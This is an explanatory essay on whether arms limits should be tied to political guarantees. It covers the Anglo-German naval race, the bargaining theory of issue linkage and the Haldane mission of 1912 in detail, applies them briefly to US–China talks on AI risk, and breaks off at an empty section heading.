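# Linking arms limits to political guarantees: the Haldane mission of 1912 and US–China talks on AI risk

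## The naval race and the idea of linking arms to political promises

Between 1898 and 1912 Germany and Britain competed in building battleships. By 1912 Britain wanted Germany to build fewer of them, and Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality if a European war broke out. In February of that year the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin to find out whether the two governments could trade one for the other, but the talks failed. The episode, which historians call the Haldane mission, is a well-documented case of a general difficulty in arms control. Rivals who might agree on weapons usually have other disputes too, and they have to decide whether to settle the issues together or separately.

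### Dreadnoughts and British sea power

A dreadnought was a battleship of the type introduced by HMS *Dreadnought*, which Britain launched in February 1906. Earlier battleships carried a few very large guns and many medium ones. The German ships then under construction, for example, had four 11-inch guns and fourteen 6.7-inch guns. The *Dreadnought* had ten 12-inch guns and no medium guns. The Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 had persuaded naval officers that fleets would now fight at long range, where only the heaviest guns did serious damage. Steam turbines also made the new ship three or four knots faster than its contemporaries. It cost £1.85 million, according to the Churchill Archives Centre's *Exercise 4*, a set of teaching materials on the race.

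The design threw the German navy into confusion. Archibald Hurd writes in his wartime history *The German Fleet* that German yards laid down no new battleship between the summer of 1905 and July 1907, while the designers started again. But the design also suddenly made Britain's long lead in older battleships worth much less.

Britain cared about that lead because it was an island with a small army, and by 1900 it imported more than half of its food. In March 1909 Sir Edward Grey, the Foreign Secretary, told the House of Commons that Germany's programme, when complete, would give it 33 dreadnoughts, the most powerful fleet the world had yet seen, and that Britain would have to rebuild its own fleet to stay ahead. The debate is printed in Hansard (1909), the official record of Parliament. "Our Navy to us is what their Army is to them," Grey said. He argued that however strong the British fleet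 became, the British army was too small to threaten Germany's independence on its own, while a superior German fleet backed by the German army would threaten Britain's existence.

The memorandum that accompanied the German navy law of 1900, which Hurd reprints, warned that an unsuccessful naval war of even a year would destroy Germany's overseas trade and cause a social crisis at home. British superiority therefore threatened Germany more than Grey suggested. But his argument still holds up, because losing trade is less serious than losing independence.

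### What the fleet laws were for

Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the Imperial Naval Office, designed the German programme and set the size of the fleet by law. The law of 1898 provided for 19 battleships and that of 1900 for 38, and both fixed the age at which the navy would automatically replace each ship. Once the Reichstag, the German parliament, had passed such a law, it had little choice but to vote the money every year. This made the programme hard to slow down, even for a chancellor who wanted to bargain with it. Amendments in 1906 and 1908 brought in dreadnoughts and raised the building rate to four large ships a year. Germany was preparing a further amendment, known as the Novelle, when Haldane arrived.

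Tirpitz did not expect to equal the Royal Navy. The memorandum of 1900 called for a fleet so strong that war with Germany would endanger even the greatest sea power's "position in the world". Britain might win the battle, but it would lose too many ships to face its other rivals. A draft from Tirpitz's budget department, in German History in Documents and Images' *The "Risk Fleet"* (1900), calculated that the German battle fleet would be one-third as strong as the British under the 1898 law and two-thirds as strong under the new law. The drafters argued that Britain could not respond by expanding at the German rate, because it had too many old ships to replace and too much trouble finding crews.

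The German fleet was meant to do more than deter Britain. Dirk Bönker's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015), published in 1914-1918-online, argues that Tirpitz also hoped to use it to make Britain accept Germany as an equal among global empires. If that is right, Germany built the ships partly to obtain political concessions, and the promise of neutrality it requested in 1912 would have been a large one. The request was therefore less of an afterthought than it can seem.

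The drafters were wrong about British building. According to Admiralty figures in Hansard (1911), Britain spent £8.5 million on new warships and their guns in 1908–09, and Germany spent £7.8 million. During the "navy scare" of 1909, many in Britain believed that Germany was secretly speeding up its programme, and Parliament paid for eight dreadnoughts in a single year. The estimates for 1911–12 were £17.6 million for Britain and £11.7 million for Germany. By the spring of 1912, on Hurd's count, Britain had laid down 30 dreadnoughts and Germany 21. The ratio in dreadnoughts was close to the one Tirpitz wanted, though Britain kept a wide margin in older ships.

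The naval race strained both countries' budgets. Germany's total naval spending rose from £6.1 million in 1898–99 to £22 million in 1911–12, according to the yearly table in Hansard's *German naval expenditure*. The British total was about twice as large, but it covered pensions, the coastguard and other items that German naval budgets left out. In Hansard (1912), Winston Churchill, then First Lord of the Admiralty (the navy minister), calculated comparable figures for 1911–12 of about £36¼ million for Britain and £21½ million for Germany.

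Both governments wanted to save money, but they wanted different agreements. Britain hoped, as Bönker puts it, to hold the competition at a low level so that clear superiority would cost less. Grey told the Commons in 1909 that any arrangement would have to rest on British superiority. He acknowledged that this would be difficult for Berlin, since a German government that signed would be accused at home of helping Britain to stay ahead. Germany would therefore want something in return, and it came to want a promise about war.

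### The entente and the Agadir crisis

The promise mattered because of Britain's ententes, or understandings, with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907. These settled colonial quarrels; Britain gave France a free hand in Morocco, for instance, and secured its own position in Egypt. Neither agreement obliged Britain to fight. The historian T. G. Otte, in *Postponing the Evil Day*, argues that Grey kept matters vague on purpose. France could not count on British help if it provoked a war, and Germany could not count on British neutrality if it attacked France, so both had a reason to be careful. Grey refused the French a guarantee because a promise in advance would turn the entente into an alliance. A pledge of neutrality to Germany would have upset the same balance in Germany's favour, and Otte likens it to a blank cheque. Otte defends Grey, whose critics hold that his policy made the division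 of Europe more rigid. On either view, a pledge would have been a large concession, because German uncertainty about what Britain would do was most of what Britain had to offer France.

In the summer of 1911 that uncertainty became dangerous. On 1 July the German ambassador told London that a warship was on its way to Agadir, a Moroccan port closed to foreign trade, to protect German firms. He also said Germany doubted that Morocco could return to its former state, which Grey took to mean that Germany was reopening the whole Moroccan question. The British Cabinet replied on 4 July that it would not recognise any new arrangement made without Britain. Germany did not answer for almost three weeks. On 21 July David Lloyd George, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, said in a speech at the Mansion House that if keeping the peace meant letting others treat Britain as of no account, "peace at that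 price would be a humiliation intolerable". The Spectator (1911) welcomed the speech that week for stating plainly what the government meant. The crisis ended in November, when Germany accepted French control of Morocco in exchange for territory in the French Congo.

The German government had now seen that Britain might side with France in a war even though no treaty required it to, and a written promise of neutrality would remove that danger. Grey drew a different lesson. In the speech printed in Hansard as *Sir Edward Grey's statement*, he told the Commons, "One does not make new friendships worth having by deserting old ones." He also argued that if Britain let it be known that it would never help a friend, however wanton the attack, it would soon have no friends in Europe, and within a few years it would be building warships "probably against the united navies of Europe". Grey was attacking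 a general policy of isolation and did not yet have a German draft in front of him, but his reasoning also applies to a neutrality pledge, at least a broad one. Such a pledge might have left Britain needing a larger navy, even though it was supposed to reduce naval spending.

### Terms

An *arms limitation* is an agreed ceiling, slowdown or rule of conduct for weapons or military technology, such as the mutual cut in naval spending that Grey suggested in 1909. A *political guarantee* is a promise about future conduct. For example, Britain, Prussia and other powers promised in 1839 to respect Belgium's neutrality, without limiting the size of their armies. The neutrality pledge that Germany sought in 1912 was also a political guarantee.

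*Linkage* means making agreement on one issue depend on what happens on another. It can make agreement easier or harder. *Enabling linkage* joins two issues so that each side gains enough on one to accept a loss on the other. In the Franco-German settlement of 1911, for example, Germany could give way over Morocco because it gained territory in the French Congo.

*Blocking linkage* means withholding or suspending a deal that both sides want, in order to win something else or to protest about it. For example, a divorced parent might refuse to agree on a school that both parents like until the other gives way over the house. A small diplomatic case occurred during the Agadir crisis. On 24 July 1911 the German ambassador told Grey that not a man had landed at Agadir, news that would have calmed British opinion, and Grey asked whether he could tell Parliament. According to Grey's account in Hansard,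 Berlin refused the next day because of Lloyd George's speech. Grey then declined to explain the speech publicly because of the tone of the German complaint.

*Separation* is the opposite approach, in which the two sides negotiate one issue on its own terms and keep going when other issues go badly. Britain and Germany did this over the Near East. Otte recounts that they reached agreement there in June 1914 after five years of talks, although they had never made a naval treaty.

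The last term is *narrow technical agreement*, a deal that covers a specific hazard or procedure and leaves the balance of power largely unchanged. Grey suggested one in the 1909 debate. The two admiralties could exchange figures on the progress of their shipbuilding, perhaps through their naval attachés, so that neither public need believe the other country was secretly gaining an advantage. The exchange would not have reduced either programme, but Grey argued that much of the alarm came from not knowing what the other side was doing, and that messages sent between ministries through ambassadors would never cure it.

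### The present case

The United States and China now face a similar choice. In September 2026 they set up government talks on AI, the SI Dialogue, named after "super intelligence", the US administration's term for all AI. The two governments also disagree over Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims and Washington arms, and over US export controls, which require licences for sending advanced chips, chipmaking tools or computing power to China. Either government could ask for a concession on one of these disputes in return for cooperating on AI, or suspend the talks in protest over it. The comparison with 1912 is loose. Britain and Germany were competing in battleships, so any limit on them directly affected the balance of power, whereas a procedure for reporting AI accidents might hardly affect it. Chips are a harder issue because their supply affects how much AI each country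 can build and run.

Can the United States and China keep their talks on AI risk separate from Taiwan, export controls and the rest of their rivalry? If they cannot, does linkage always make narrow technical agreements fail, or does the outcome depend on what the two sides link and why?

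## How tying two issues together changes a bargain

Linkage can help or harm a negotiation, depending on what each side would have without a deal and how the extra issue changes what each would gain or lose by agreeing. Political scientists and economists worked out much of the theory between 1979 and 1995, and most of it uses only simple arithmetic.

### The bargaining range

A government will sign a deal only if it prefers the deal to what happens otherwise. The *bargaining range* is the set of deals that both sides prefer to having no deal. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) illustrates it with two people who can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. If they don't agree, they can fight for the whole sum at a cost of $20 each. With even odds, fighting is worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, less $20), so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

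In the general version, the thing in dispute is worth 1, state A would win a war with probability *p*, and war would cost A *a* and B *b*. A prefers any share above *p* − *a* to war, and B prefers any outcome that gives A less than *p* + *b*. Since war costs both sides something, *p* − *a* is always less than *p* + *b*, and both sides prefer any deal between the two to fighting. But they may not see that such deals exist. If each person in the $100 example feels certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split can satisfy both.

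When arms talks fail, the two sides usually build more arms rather than go to war immediately. Each side still judges the deal by comparing it with carrying on as before.

### A worked example

The scores in this example are illustrative and are not estimates of what the British and German governments wanted in 1912. Carrying on as before scores zero.

| Deal | Britain | Germany | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
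| Naval limit alone | +4 | −1 | Germany refuses |
| Neutrality pledge alone | −6 | +8 | Britain refuses |
| Naval limit and neutrality pledge | −2 | +7 | Britain refuses |
| Non-aggression promise alone | −1 | +2 | Britain refuses |
| Naval limit and non-aggression promise | +3 | +1 | Both accept |

A naval limit alone saves Britain money and preserves its lead, but Germany gives up ships for nothing. With a neutrality pledge alone, Britain is the one that gets nothing in return. Joining the two gives each side what it asked for, but one side may still lose more than it gains. If Britain gains 4 from the limit and loses 6 from the pledge, it will refuse, even if Germany's net gain of 7 would leave the two countries together better off by 5.

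If Britain instead makes a milder promise, not to attack Germany, Britain loses only 1 and Germany gains 2. Neither this promise nor the naval limit would be agreed alone, but together they leave both sides better off, so this is enabling linkage. The joint gain is 4, which is less than the 5 from the failed package, but that package would have left one side worse off.

Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that most of the well-known proposals for linkage seemed to come from countries trying to use their strength on one issue to win on another. They added a second motive from the economics of exchange. By linking issues, countries can trade concessions as people trade goods, and so reach agreements that benefit both sides but would fail if negotiated separately.

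*Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) treats the list of issues as something negotiators choose. Adding or removing an issue can create, widen, narrow or destroy a bargaining range. It can also help the stronger side take more.

In blocking linkage, one side destroys a deal by adding an issue to it. Suppose an accident hotline is worth +1 to each of two rival governments, so both would sign. The first then announces that it will sign only if the second also makes a concession on a separate dispute, which is worth −3 to the second. The whole deal is now worth −2 to the second government, so it refuses, and both lose the hotline. If the first government drops the demand, the deal is again worth +1 to each.

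In this example, blocking linkage can also win only a small concession, because a government will agree to the demand only if it loses less than 1, the value of the hotline to it. The threat is not very believable, because if the other side holds firm, the government that made it would do better to sign anyway. Narrow technical agreements are therefore a poor means of winning large concessions. They are also easy to suspend. Protest is a bigger danger to the hotline in this example than hard bargaining, because a government that walks away loses only 1 and may accept that loss to show its anger about something else.

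Haas (1980), in *Why Collaborate?*, argued that governments redraw the boundaries of an issue as their knowledge and goals change, and so come to treat separate subjects as connected. He distinguished *tactical* linkage, which joins unrelated subjects for leverage, from *substantive* linkage, which joins subjects because the parties think they belong together. The link between the hotline and the separate dispute is tactical, and the government that made it can undo it. The link between warships and neutrality is substantive, since a fleet matters most in a war and the pledge concerns who will fight in one. Both navies would therefore consider neutrality even if it were left off the agenda.

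Haas also warned against packaging issues too early. *Issue linkage in the Law of the Sea*, a 2011 blog post, quotes his judgment that the United Nations talks on the oceans were a "premature" case of linkage, because they joined subjects that had little in common beyond the ocean. The post calls this "really wrong". The outcome gives some support to each view, since governments completed the package in 1982 but the United States refused to sign it because of the rules on deep-sea mining.

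### What decides whether a package passes

The milder package works because the two sides have different priorities. Britain gains four times as much from the naval limit as Germany loses, and Germany gains twice as much from the promise as Britain loses. McKibben (2008), in *The Effects of Issue Linkage on State Bargaining Strategies*, treats such differences in priorities as a central feature of the setting in which states bargain. If Germany lost as much from the naval limit as Britain gained, Germany's total would fall from +1 to −2 and the package would fail.

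Real negotiators must guess each other's scores, and each side has a reason to mislead. Britain could demand deeper naval cuts if Germany believed that Britain would lose 3 points rather than 1 by making the promise. Fearon considers private information, combined with the incentive to misrepresent it, one of the two main reasons rational states miss deals that both would prefer to war. Private information may also discourage linkage. The political scientist James Morrow, whose work Fearon cites, pointed out that offering to add something to a deal can look like weakness.

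Much also depends on whether one side can offer the other a *side payment*, meaning money or another benefit that makes a deal acceptable. In the package that failed, Germany gained 7 and Britain lost 2, so a German payment worth more than 2 and less than 7 would have left both ahead. Governments have sometimes settled large questions this way. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. But money does not always buy security cooperation. In 1877 the British prime minister, Lord Beaconsfield, asked Vienna how much money it wanted for an alliance against Russia, but he did not get one.

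Fearon argues that payments and links to other issues could in principle make almost any dispute divisible, but that domestic politics often rules them out. Nationalism, for example, made it much harder for leaders to trade territory as earlier monarchs had done. In reply, Powell (2006) argues that a bargaining range exists even when the parties cannot divide the thing they want. He sees the obstacle as their inability to rely on each other to keep to the settlement.

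The table has no column for France, although a British pledge of neutrality might harm France more than anyone. France could not veto an Anglo-German agreement, but it could respond by making its own terms with Germany or by ceasing to help Britain elsewhere. Britain would have to count that response in its own score. A deal that harms a third country can therefore harm a signatory too. The hotline avoids this problem because it harms nobody outside the deal.

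The table also gives each government a single score, as if it were one person. In practice, a package must get past legislatures, ministries and armed services. If each body has a 90 percent chance of approving, independently of the rest, a deal that needs two approvals has an 81 percent chance of passing, and a deal that needs five has a 59 percent chance. Linkage tends to raise the number of approvals needed. A hotline might need approval from only a few officials, but a hotline tied to a territorial dispute would need approval from everyone with a say over the territory. Extra issues also take more time and information to negotiate. Sebenius warned about this, and *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2004) reports that Tollison and Willett did too.

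A package can get around a veto, though, if it offers something to whoever holds the veto. Musgrave (2010), in *Entangling Alliances*, modelled a president who bargains with both Congress and a foreign government. Congress will veto any movement on one issue and the foreign government will veto any on another, so neither issue can be changed on its own. The president can propose moving on both at once, so that each opponent gains on one issue what it loses on the other.

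Musgrave applied the model to Richard Nixon's administration, which persuaded Japan to restrict textile exports by tying them to the return of Okinawa, a Japanese prefecture that the United States still occupied. The administration had similar leverage over Taiwan but refused to tie textiles to security there. Musgrave concluded that a leader's power to resist linkage may matter more than the power to impose it. This is encouraging for keeping issues separate, but the evidence comes from dealings between allies of very unequal strength.

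### The commitment problem

A package that benefits both sides can still fail if at least one of them would later have a reason to break it. No court or police force can compel a great power to keep its word, so the other side may not trust it to carry out the deal. Fearon calls this a *commitment problem*.

Even under the successful package in the table, each country does better by breaking the deal while the other keeps it. Germany gets +1 if both countries keep the deal, but +2 if it accepts Britain's promise and builds the ships anyway, which leaves Britain with −1. Britain gets +3 if both keep the deal and +4 if it breaks its promise while Germany limits its fleet.

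Repeating the bargain can remove the temptation to cheat on shipbuilding. If the scores recur every year and Britain ends the deal as soon as it catches Germany cheating, Germany would gain an extra 1 in the year it cheated and lose 1 in every later year. It would do better to comply as long as next year mattered to it at least half as much as this year. This assumes that Britain would notice the cheating, which raises the separate problem of transparency in arms control.

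A promise about war is harder to protect in this way, because it is tested only when a war is about to start. By then the threat to cancel the agreement may do little to deter a breach. Fearon compares the problem to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of future cooperation does not protect them, however long they expect to be neighbours, because the victim of a single betrayal cannot retaliate.

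Some concessions also change who is stronger, and the stronger side can then demand better terms. Fearon's model of a power shift shows how much this can matter. Suppose a declining state has an even chance of winning a war this year but only a 30 percent chance from next year on. The thing in dispute is worth 1 a year, war costs the state 1, and each year counts for 90 percent as much as the one before, so permanent possession is worth 10.

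Fighting now is worth 4 to the declining state (half of 10, less 1). If it waits, its rival can give it at most everything at stake this year, worth 1. From next year the stronger rival will concede only enough to make war not worth fighting, which is 0.2 a year. Waiting is therefore worth 2.8 in today's terms, so the state fights. Both would do better if the declining state received 0.45 a year for ever, worth 4.5, but the rival cannot bind itself to keep that promise once it is stronger.

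Fearon's historical example is Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted some small Finnish islands, apparently for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they thought he would use the islands to demand more, and the two countries went to war. Fearon suggests that Stalin's inability to commit to making no further demands helped cause a war that neither side wanted. The same reasoning applies to a broad pledge of neutrality. If the pledge allowed Germany to defeat France, a much stronger Germany would have little reason to respect a naval limit afterwards.

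It therefore matters who has to act first and whether either side can take back what it has given. *Exchange and Reciprocity in International Negotiations* describes how, when two parties fulfil their promises in turn, the one that goes first risks exploitation. Breaking the exchange into small steps reduces the risk. Germany could lay down one fewer ship this year and one fewer the next, and could start building again if Britain disappointed it. A pledge of neutrality is harder to divide. France would react as soon as it heard of the pledge, and Britain could not restore French confidence just by cancelling it.

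Linkage can also strengthen a promise. If two countries profit from a trade treaty and tie a shakier agreement to it, breaking the shakier agreement puts those profits at risk. *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* finds that linkage makes cooperation easier if the issues are independent. It helps even more if they are substitutes, meaning that each agreement would partly make up for the loss of the other, because losing both at once would be especially painful. Linkage makes cooperation harder if the issues are complements, meaning that each agreement is worth more alongside the other. It also means that the stronger agreement may collapse because of a quarrel over the weaker one.

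### Evidence from alliance and trade talks

Two sets of statistical studies test whether enabling linkage works. Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, studied negotiations over European military alliances between 1860 and 1945. Signed treaties alone cannot show whether an offer made agreement more likely, so Poast also used published diplomatic histories to find negotiations that failed. He then matched talks that included an offer of trade cooperation with similar talks that did not. According to *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, the doctoral dissertation in which he developed this work, the offer raised the probability of agreement by 36 percentage points.

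That estimate may be too high, because historians are less likely to record an offer that led nowhere. Allowing for unrecorded offers lowers the largest possible effect to 23 points. The number of cases is also small. The full dataset covers 308 negotiations from 1815 to 1945. Of these, 127 failed and only 12 included a trade offer.

For 1815 to 1859, the same method gives the opposite result, with trade offers lowering the probability of agreement by 51 percentage points. Free-trade treaties were not yet a normal part of European diplomacy, and governments often suspected Britain's motives in proposing them. In 1816, for example, Spain wanted British help against rebellions in its colonies but refused when Britain asked it to open the colonies to trade in return. Neither estimate is precise because there are so few cases, but the contrast fits the theory that an extra issue helps only if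 the other side wants it.

The dissertation also examined whether linked promises last by studying buffer states, which are especially exposed to invasion because they lie between two rivals that recently fought a war. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions suffered fewer invasions than those in other arrangements, and their allies took advantage of them less often.

Poast's results cannot show that this would hold for an arms limit between rivals. Prospective allies usually want protection from somebody else, and trade can enrich both without weakening either one's defences, whereas rivals who limit arms are worried about each other. Poast's later book, discussed in a roundtable at the international security forum ISSF, explains success mainly by whether the would-be allies agree on whom to fight and how, and whether either has an attractive alternative. One of its main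 cases is the failure of the Anglo-German alliance talks of 1901. If compatible war plans matter that much even among possible allies, a trade concession will not do much to help two countries that are planning to fight each other reach an agreement.

The other evidence comes from agricultural trade. Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, analysed American negotiations with Japan and the European Union between 1970 and 1999. An earlier version, *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions* (2001), describes the data as 267 cases, each concerning a commodity under negotiation. Davis used an ordered probit, a statistical model for ranked outcomes, to estimate how much the structure of the talks affected the degree of liberalisation.

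Davis distinguished weakly linked negotiations, in which issues share an agenda but each can finish at its own pace, from strongly linked ones, in which the parties must accept or reject everything together. A strong link between agriculture and industry made major liberalisation substantially more likely in both Japan and Europe. Davis attributed this to domestic politics. Manufacturers could gain access to foreign markets only if their own government gave way on farming, so those who wanted access lobbied against the farmers. In the Uruguay Round of world trade talks, which was strongly linked, the European Union agreed to cut domestic farm subsidies by 20 percent. Yet it refused to lift its ban on American beef even when the United States imposed sanctions.

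Besides linkage, rulings that a policy broke trade law also worked in some cases. They were the most important factor for Japan but had no significant effect on Europe. Rival military powers rarely have a comparable court. They may also lack a comparable lobby, because exporters can count the money they will make from a trade deal, while an arms limit mostly makes a danger less likely.

Neither author measured blocking linkage, which leaves another gap in the evidence. Davis left out informal links, such as the fear that a trade quarrel will damage security cooperation, because they are present in nearly all negotiations and hard to measure. These informal links may matter most between rivals. A dispute over territory can stop talks on a hotline even if the terms don't mention territory.

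## The Haldane mission and the wording of a neutrality pledge

Before Haldane went to Berlin, Britain and Germany had disagreed for more than two years about whether to settle naval or political questions first. In 1912 they agreed to discuss the two together, and they then argued over the wording of the political promise. Small changes in that wording determined whether Britain could help France in a war.

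### The talks of 1909 to 1911

Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg became German Chancellor in July 1909 and soon sent for the British ambassador. He said he knew that Britain saw the naval question as the chief obstacle to good relations. He was ready to make proposals about it, but only as part of a general understanding that neither country had hostile designs on the other. *How Britain Strove for Peace* (Cook, 1914) recounts these talks from the British side. It is a wartime pamphlet written to defend British policy, so it is more reliable on what each government offered than on their reasons.

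Bethmann could not offer fewer ships, because the Reichstag would not have accepted a change to the navy law as a whole. He offered instead to discuss "retarding the rate" of building. He never defined the phrase, but the British understood him to mean fewer large ships in the early years and more in the later ones, with the same total by 1918.

In December 1908, his predecessor, Bernhard von Bülow, drew up a plan to spread the construction of large ships more evenly. As Sondhaus explains in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910*, the law provided for four large ships a year until 1911 and two a year from 1912 to 1917. Bülow proposed three a year from 1909 to 1914 and two a year after that. Either way, Germany would have started 24 ships between 1909 and 1917. Tirpitz still rejected the plan as a "humiliation".

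Bethmann wanted two promises in return for a slowdown. Neither country would attack the other, and if a third power or group of powers attacked one of them, the other would stand aside. The British government had no objection to the first promise but objected to the second because of how the European alliances worked. In Cook's example, if Austria and Russia went to war, Germany would join its ally Austria. France would then have to help Russia against the two powers, and Britain would have to stand aside while France fought Germany, whatever the war was about. Cook suspects that Germany would have arranged such a sequence on purpose, but the promise would have had the same effect if nobody had planned it.

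Britain declined in the autumn of 1909. It offered instead to settle specific disputes, such as the one over the Baghdad railway, a German project to build a line across Turkish territory towards the Persian Gulf.

In August 1910 the British government dropped its demand that Germany cut its existing naval programme and was willing to discuss a slowdown instead. It also proposed that Germany not increase the programme and that the two navies exchange information on their shipbuilding progress. It offered a political assurance that none of its agreements with other countries was directed against Germany.

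The German replies over the next nine months were hard to reconcile. In October 1910 Berlin asked what Britain would give in return for a promise not to increase the programme. While London was considering its answer, the Kaiser told the British ambassador that he would never accept such a limit. In March 1911 Bethmann told the Reichstag that arms control was impracticable because no country could be sure that its neighbour was not secretly exceeding its share. In May Germany withdrew the offer of a slowdown, saying that its shipyards needed steady orders, but said it would consider proposals for mutual spending cuts that left the navy law unchanged.

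The proposed exchange of information, a narrow technical agreement of the kind Grey had suggested in 1909, got furthest. According to Cook, Britain accepted the German conditions on all essential points at the end of January 1912, and Germany never answered. Within days of Britain's acceptance, the two governments were discussing ships, colonies and neutrality together. Cook gives no reason for Germany's silence. The larger negotiation may have pushed the smaller one aside, or Germany may simply have lost interest.

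By early 1911 Britain had also accepted the German view that a political agreement should come before a naval one. The two governments then disagreed about what kind of political agreement it should be. Germany preferred a general formula, while Britain wanted to settle specific disputes, as it had with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907. British ministers pointed out that a general formula would go further than anything Britain had with any other country, short of an alliance, and that France and Russia might misunderstand it. In May Berlin replied that the British suggestions might do as a basis, though it still preferred a formula. The Agadir crisis then interrupted the talks.

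### The memorandum that Cassel took to Berlin

Two businessmen restarted the talks in January 1912. Albert Ballin ran the Hamburg-America shipping line and was a friend of the Kaiser. Sir Ernest Cassel was a German-born financier in London with good connections in the British government. On 29 January Cassel brought to Berlin a short memorandum that Grey, Churchill and Lloyd George had prepared. They made three points:

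1. Germany would recognise that naval superiority was essential to Britain. It would not increase its present naval programme and spending, and would if possible slow and reduce them.
2. Britain did not want to interfere with German colonial expansion, and was ready to discuss whatever Germany hoped for.
3. Britain would welcome proposals for mutual assurances that neither country would join in aggressive designs or combinations against the other.

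The British ministers wanted the first point and offered the other two in exchange. This was not an offer of neutrality, since a country that promises not to join an attack on Germany can still fight Germany if Germany attacks another country.

The word "present" in the first point also mattered a good deal. Under the existing law, the rate of German building was due to halve in 1912 anyway. Sondhaus found that Tirpitz had never intended to let this happen and was planning as early as 1908 to fill the gap with another bill, which became the Novelle of 1912. The British government knew that the Novelle would add battleships but had not seen the text.

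German leaders had their own reasons to be hopeful. On 10 January, as Röhl (2014) recounts in *Doomed to failure*, Bethmann told the Kaiser that an agreement with Britain would bring Germany a great colonial empire made up of the Portuguese and Dutch colonies and the Belgian Congo, and would "drive a wedge into the Triple Entente" of Britain, France and Russia. The Kaiser believed that fear of his fleet had brought the British to the table, while Tirpitz thought the approach was a trick to stop the fleet. Both beliefs were reasons to keep building. If the fleet had frightened Britain into negotiating, more ships might get better terms, and if the British were trying to sabotage the fleet, Germany should carry on.

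On 7 February the Kaiser opened the Reichstag and announced increases in both the navy and the army. Haldane started his meetings the next day.

### Haldane in Berlin

Haldane was a natural choice because he could negotiate in German and knew the Kaiser, with whom he had discussed the Baghdad railway at Windsor in 1907. But he had no power to conclude an agreement. Asquith, who was Prime Minister at the time and helped to send him, describes him in *The Genesis of the War* (1923) as more an explorer than a negotiator. Haldane dated his arrival to 8 February, although Cook gives the 9th. The meetings took three days.

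Haldane met Bethmann at the British embassy on 8 February. He said that Germany had every right to arm, but that if it did, other countries would draw together for their own security, and were already doing so. He also told Bethmann, who seemed relieved, that Britain had no secret military treaties. This was true, although British and French officers had been comparing plans since 1906.

Haldane then said that if Germany attacked France and tried to occupy French territory, it could not count on British neutrality. Britain could not let Germany take the French ports on the Channel, and it had treaty obligations to Belgium, Portugal and Japan. Britain also relied on the sea for food and raw materials, so it would lay down two ships for every one Germany added. Bethmann took this well, but remarked that his admirals and generals were difficult. Haldane replied that his own were at least as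 bad. Bethmann also raised the idea of a neutrality formula that first day, when he already knew from Haldane's warning that Britain would not promise to stay neutral if Germany attacked France.

The next day Haldane had lunch with the Kaiser and then spent nearly three hours with him and Tirpitz, talking only about ships. Tirpitz wanted Britain to accept some understanding about its own shipbuilding. He objected to the two-power standard, the British rule that the Royal Navy should be as strong as the next two navies combined. Haldane would not negotiate on this. He said that a friendship agreement would be "bones without flesh", and that the world would laugh at it, if Germany began by building more ships and so forced Britain to build twice as many.

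They could not agree on a ratio, so they decided to leave ships out of the agreement. The two governments would first make a political agreement. The Kaiser would then tell the German public that the agreement had changed his mind about the new navy law, and that he would delay it and spread the building over a longer period. Tirpitz was prepared to start the first of the three extra battleships in 1913 instead of 1912, but he would not give up any of them.

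This was a poor exchange for Britain even before anyone discussed neutrality. Britain would have to commit itself first, in a signed agreement. The German part, as Cook notes, would be only an "understanding", so Germany could have sped up again without breaking a treaty. The advantage for both sides was that neither government would have to defend a naval ratio in public, and the Kaiser could present the delay as his own decision.

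During this meeting the Kaiser handed Haldane a confidential copy of the Novelle. It was long and complicated, and Haldane put it in his pocket without reading it. That evening he dined with Bethmann and then saw the French ambassador, Jules Cambon. He assured Cambon that Britain would stay loyal to France and wanted only to reduce tension with Germany, a *détente* rather than an *entente*.

Haldane's last important meeting was with Bethmann on Saturday 10 February, when he again asked for slower shipbuilding. Bethmann seemed to agree personally but described the forces against him as almost impossible to overcome. He also said that he could not treat the slowdown separately from the neutrality formula, and he now proposed a text. Haldane told him there was no chance at all that Britain would accept it. The two men redrafted it as a promise that neither country would attack the other without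 provocation. Bethmann did not say whether that would be enough.

The talks went better on the Baghdad railway and Africa, and Haldane went home hopeful. But he told his colleagues that he expected Germany to insist on the new navy law and that he thought Tirpitz might replace Bethmann as Chancellor. He also worried that nobody had steady control of German foreign policy. The foreign minister, the Chancellor and the Kaiser might each give a visitor a different answer.

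### What the Admiralty found in the Novelle

In London, the Admiralty's experts read the bill that Haldane had carried home. They already knew about the three battleships, but the rest of the bill surprised them. It provided for a third active squadron, about 15,000 more men, and more torpedo boats and submarines than they had expected even in their most pessimistic calculations. Cook gives the official estimate of the cost as £13 million.

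The crews mattered as much as the ships, because a battleship in reserve has to collect a full crew before it can fight, which takes time and attracts attention. According to Asquith, Germany would keep four-fifths of its whole navy constantly ready for war under the Novelle, including 25 battleships and eight battlecruisers (faster, less heavily armoured ships with battleship guns). Britain would have had less warning of an attack and would have needed to keep more of its own fleet fully manned in home waters.

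Tirpitz's offer covered only the dates of three battleships, and Haldane had not yet read the bill's sections on crews and smaller vessels. If Britain had accepted the slowdown in Berlin, it would have made concessions in return for a delay to the battleships, which it already knew about, and the sections that turned out to worry the Admiralty most would have stayed the same.

Britain had drawn up its naval estimates for the coming year on the assumption that the German programme would not change, and ministers now expected to add at least £3 million. The Germans disputed the Admiralty's reading of the bill, and Churchill said he was willing to let experts from both sides check the figures.

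On 14 February the Cabinet discussed what to do next. Lewis Harcourt, the Colonial Secretary, and Lord Crewe, the India Secretary, wanted to continue the talks on colonies. Asquith and Lloyd George wanted to continue them only if Germany reversed its naval increase. Germany had already made limits on its shipbuilding conditional on a neutrality pledge.

### The successive drafts

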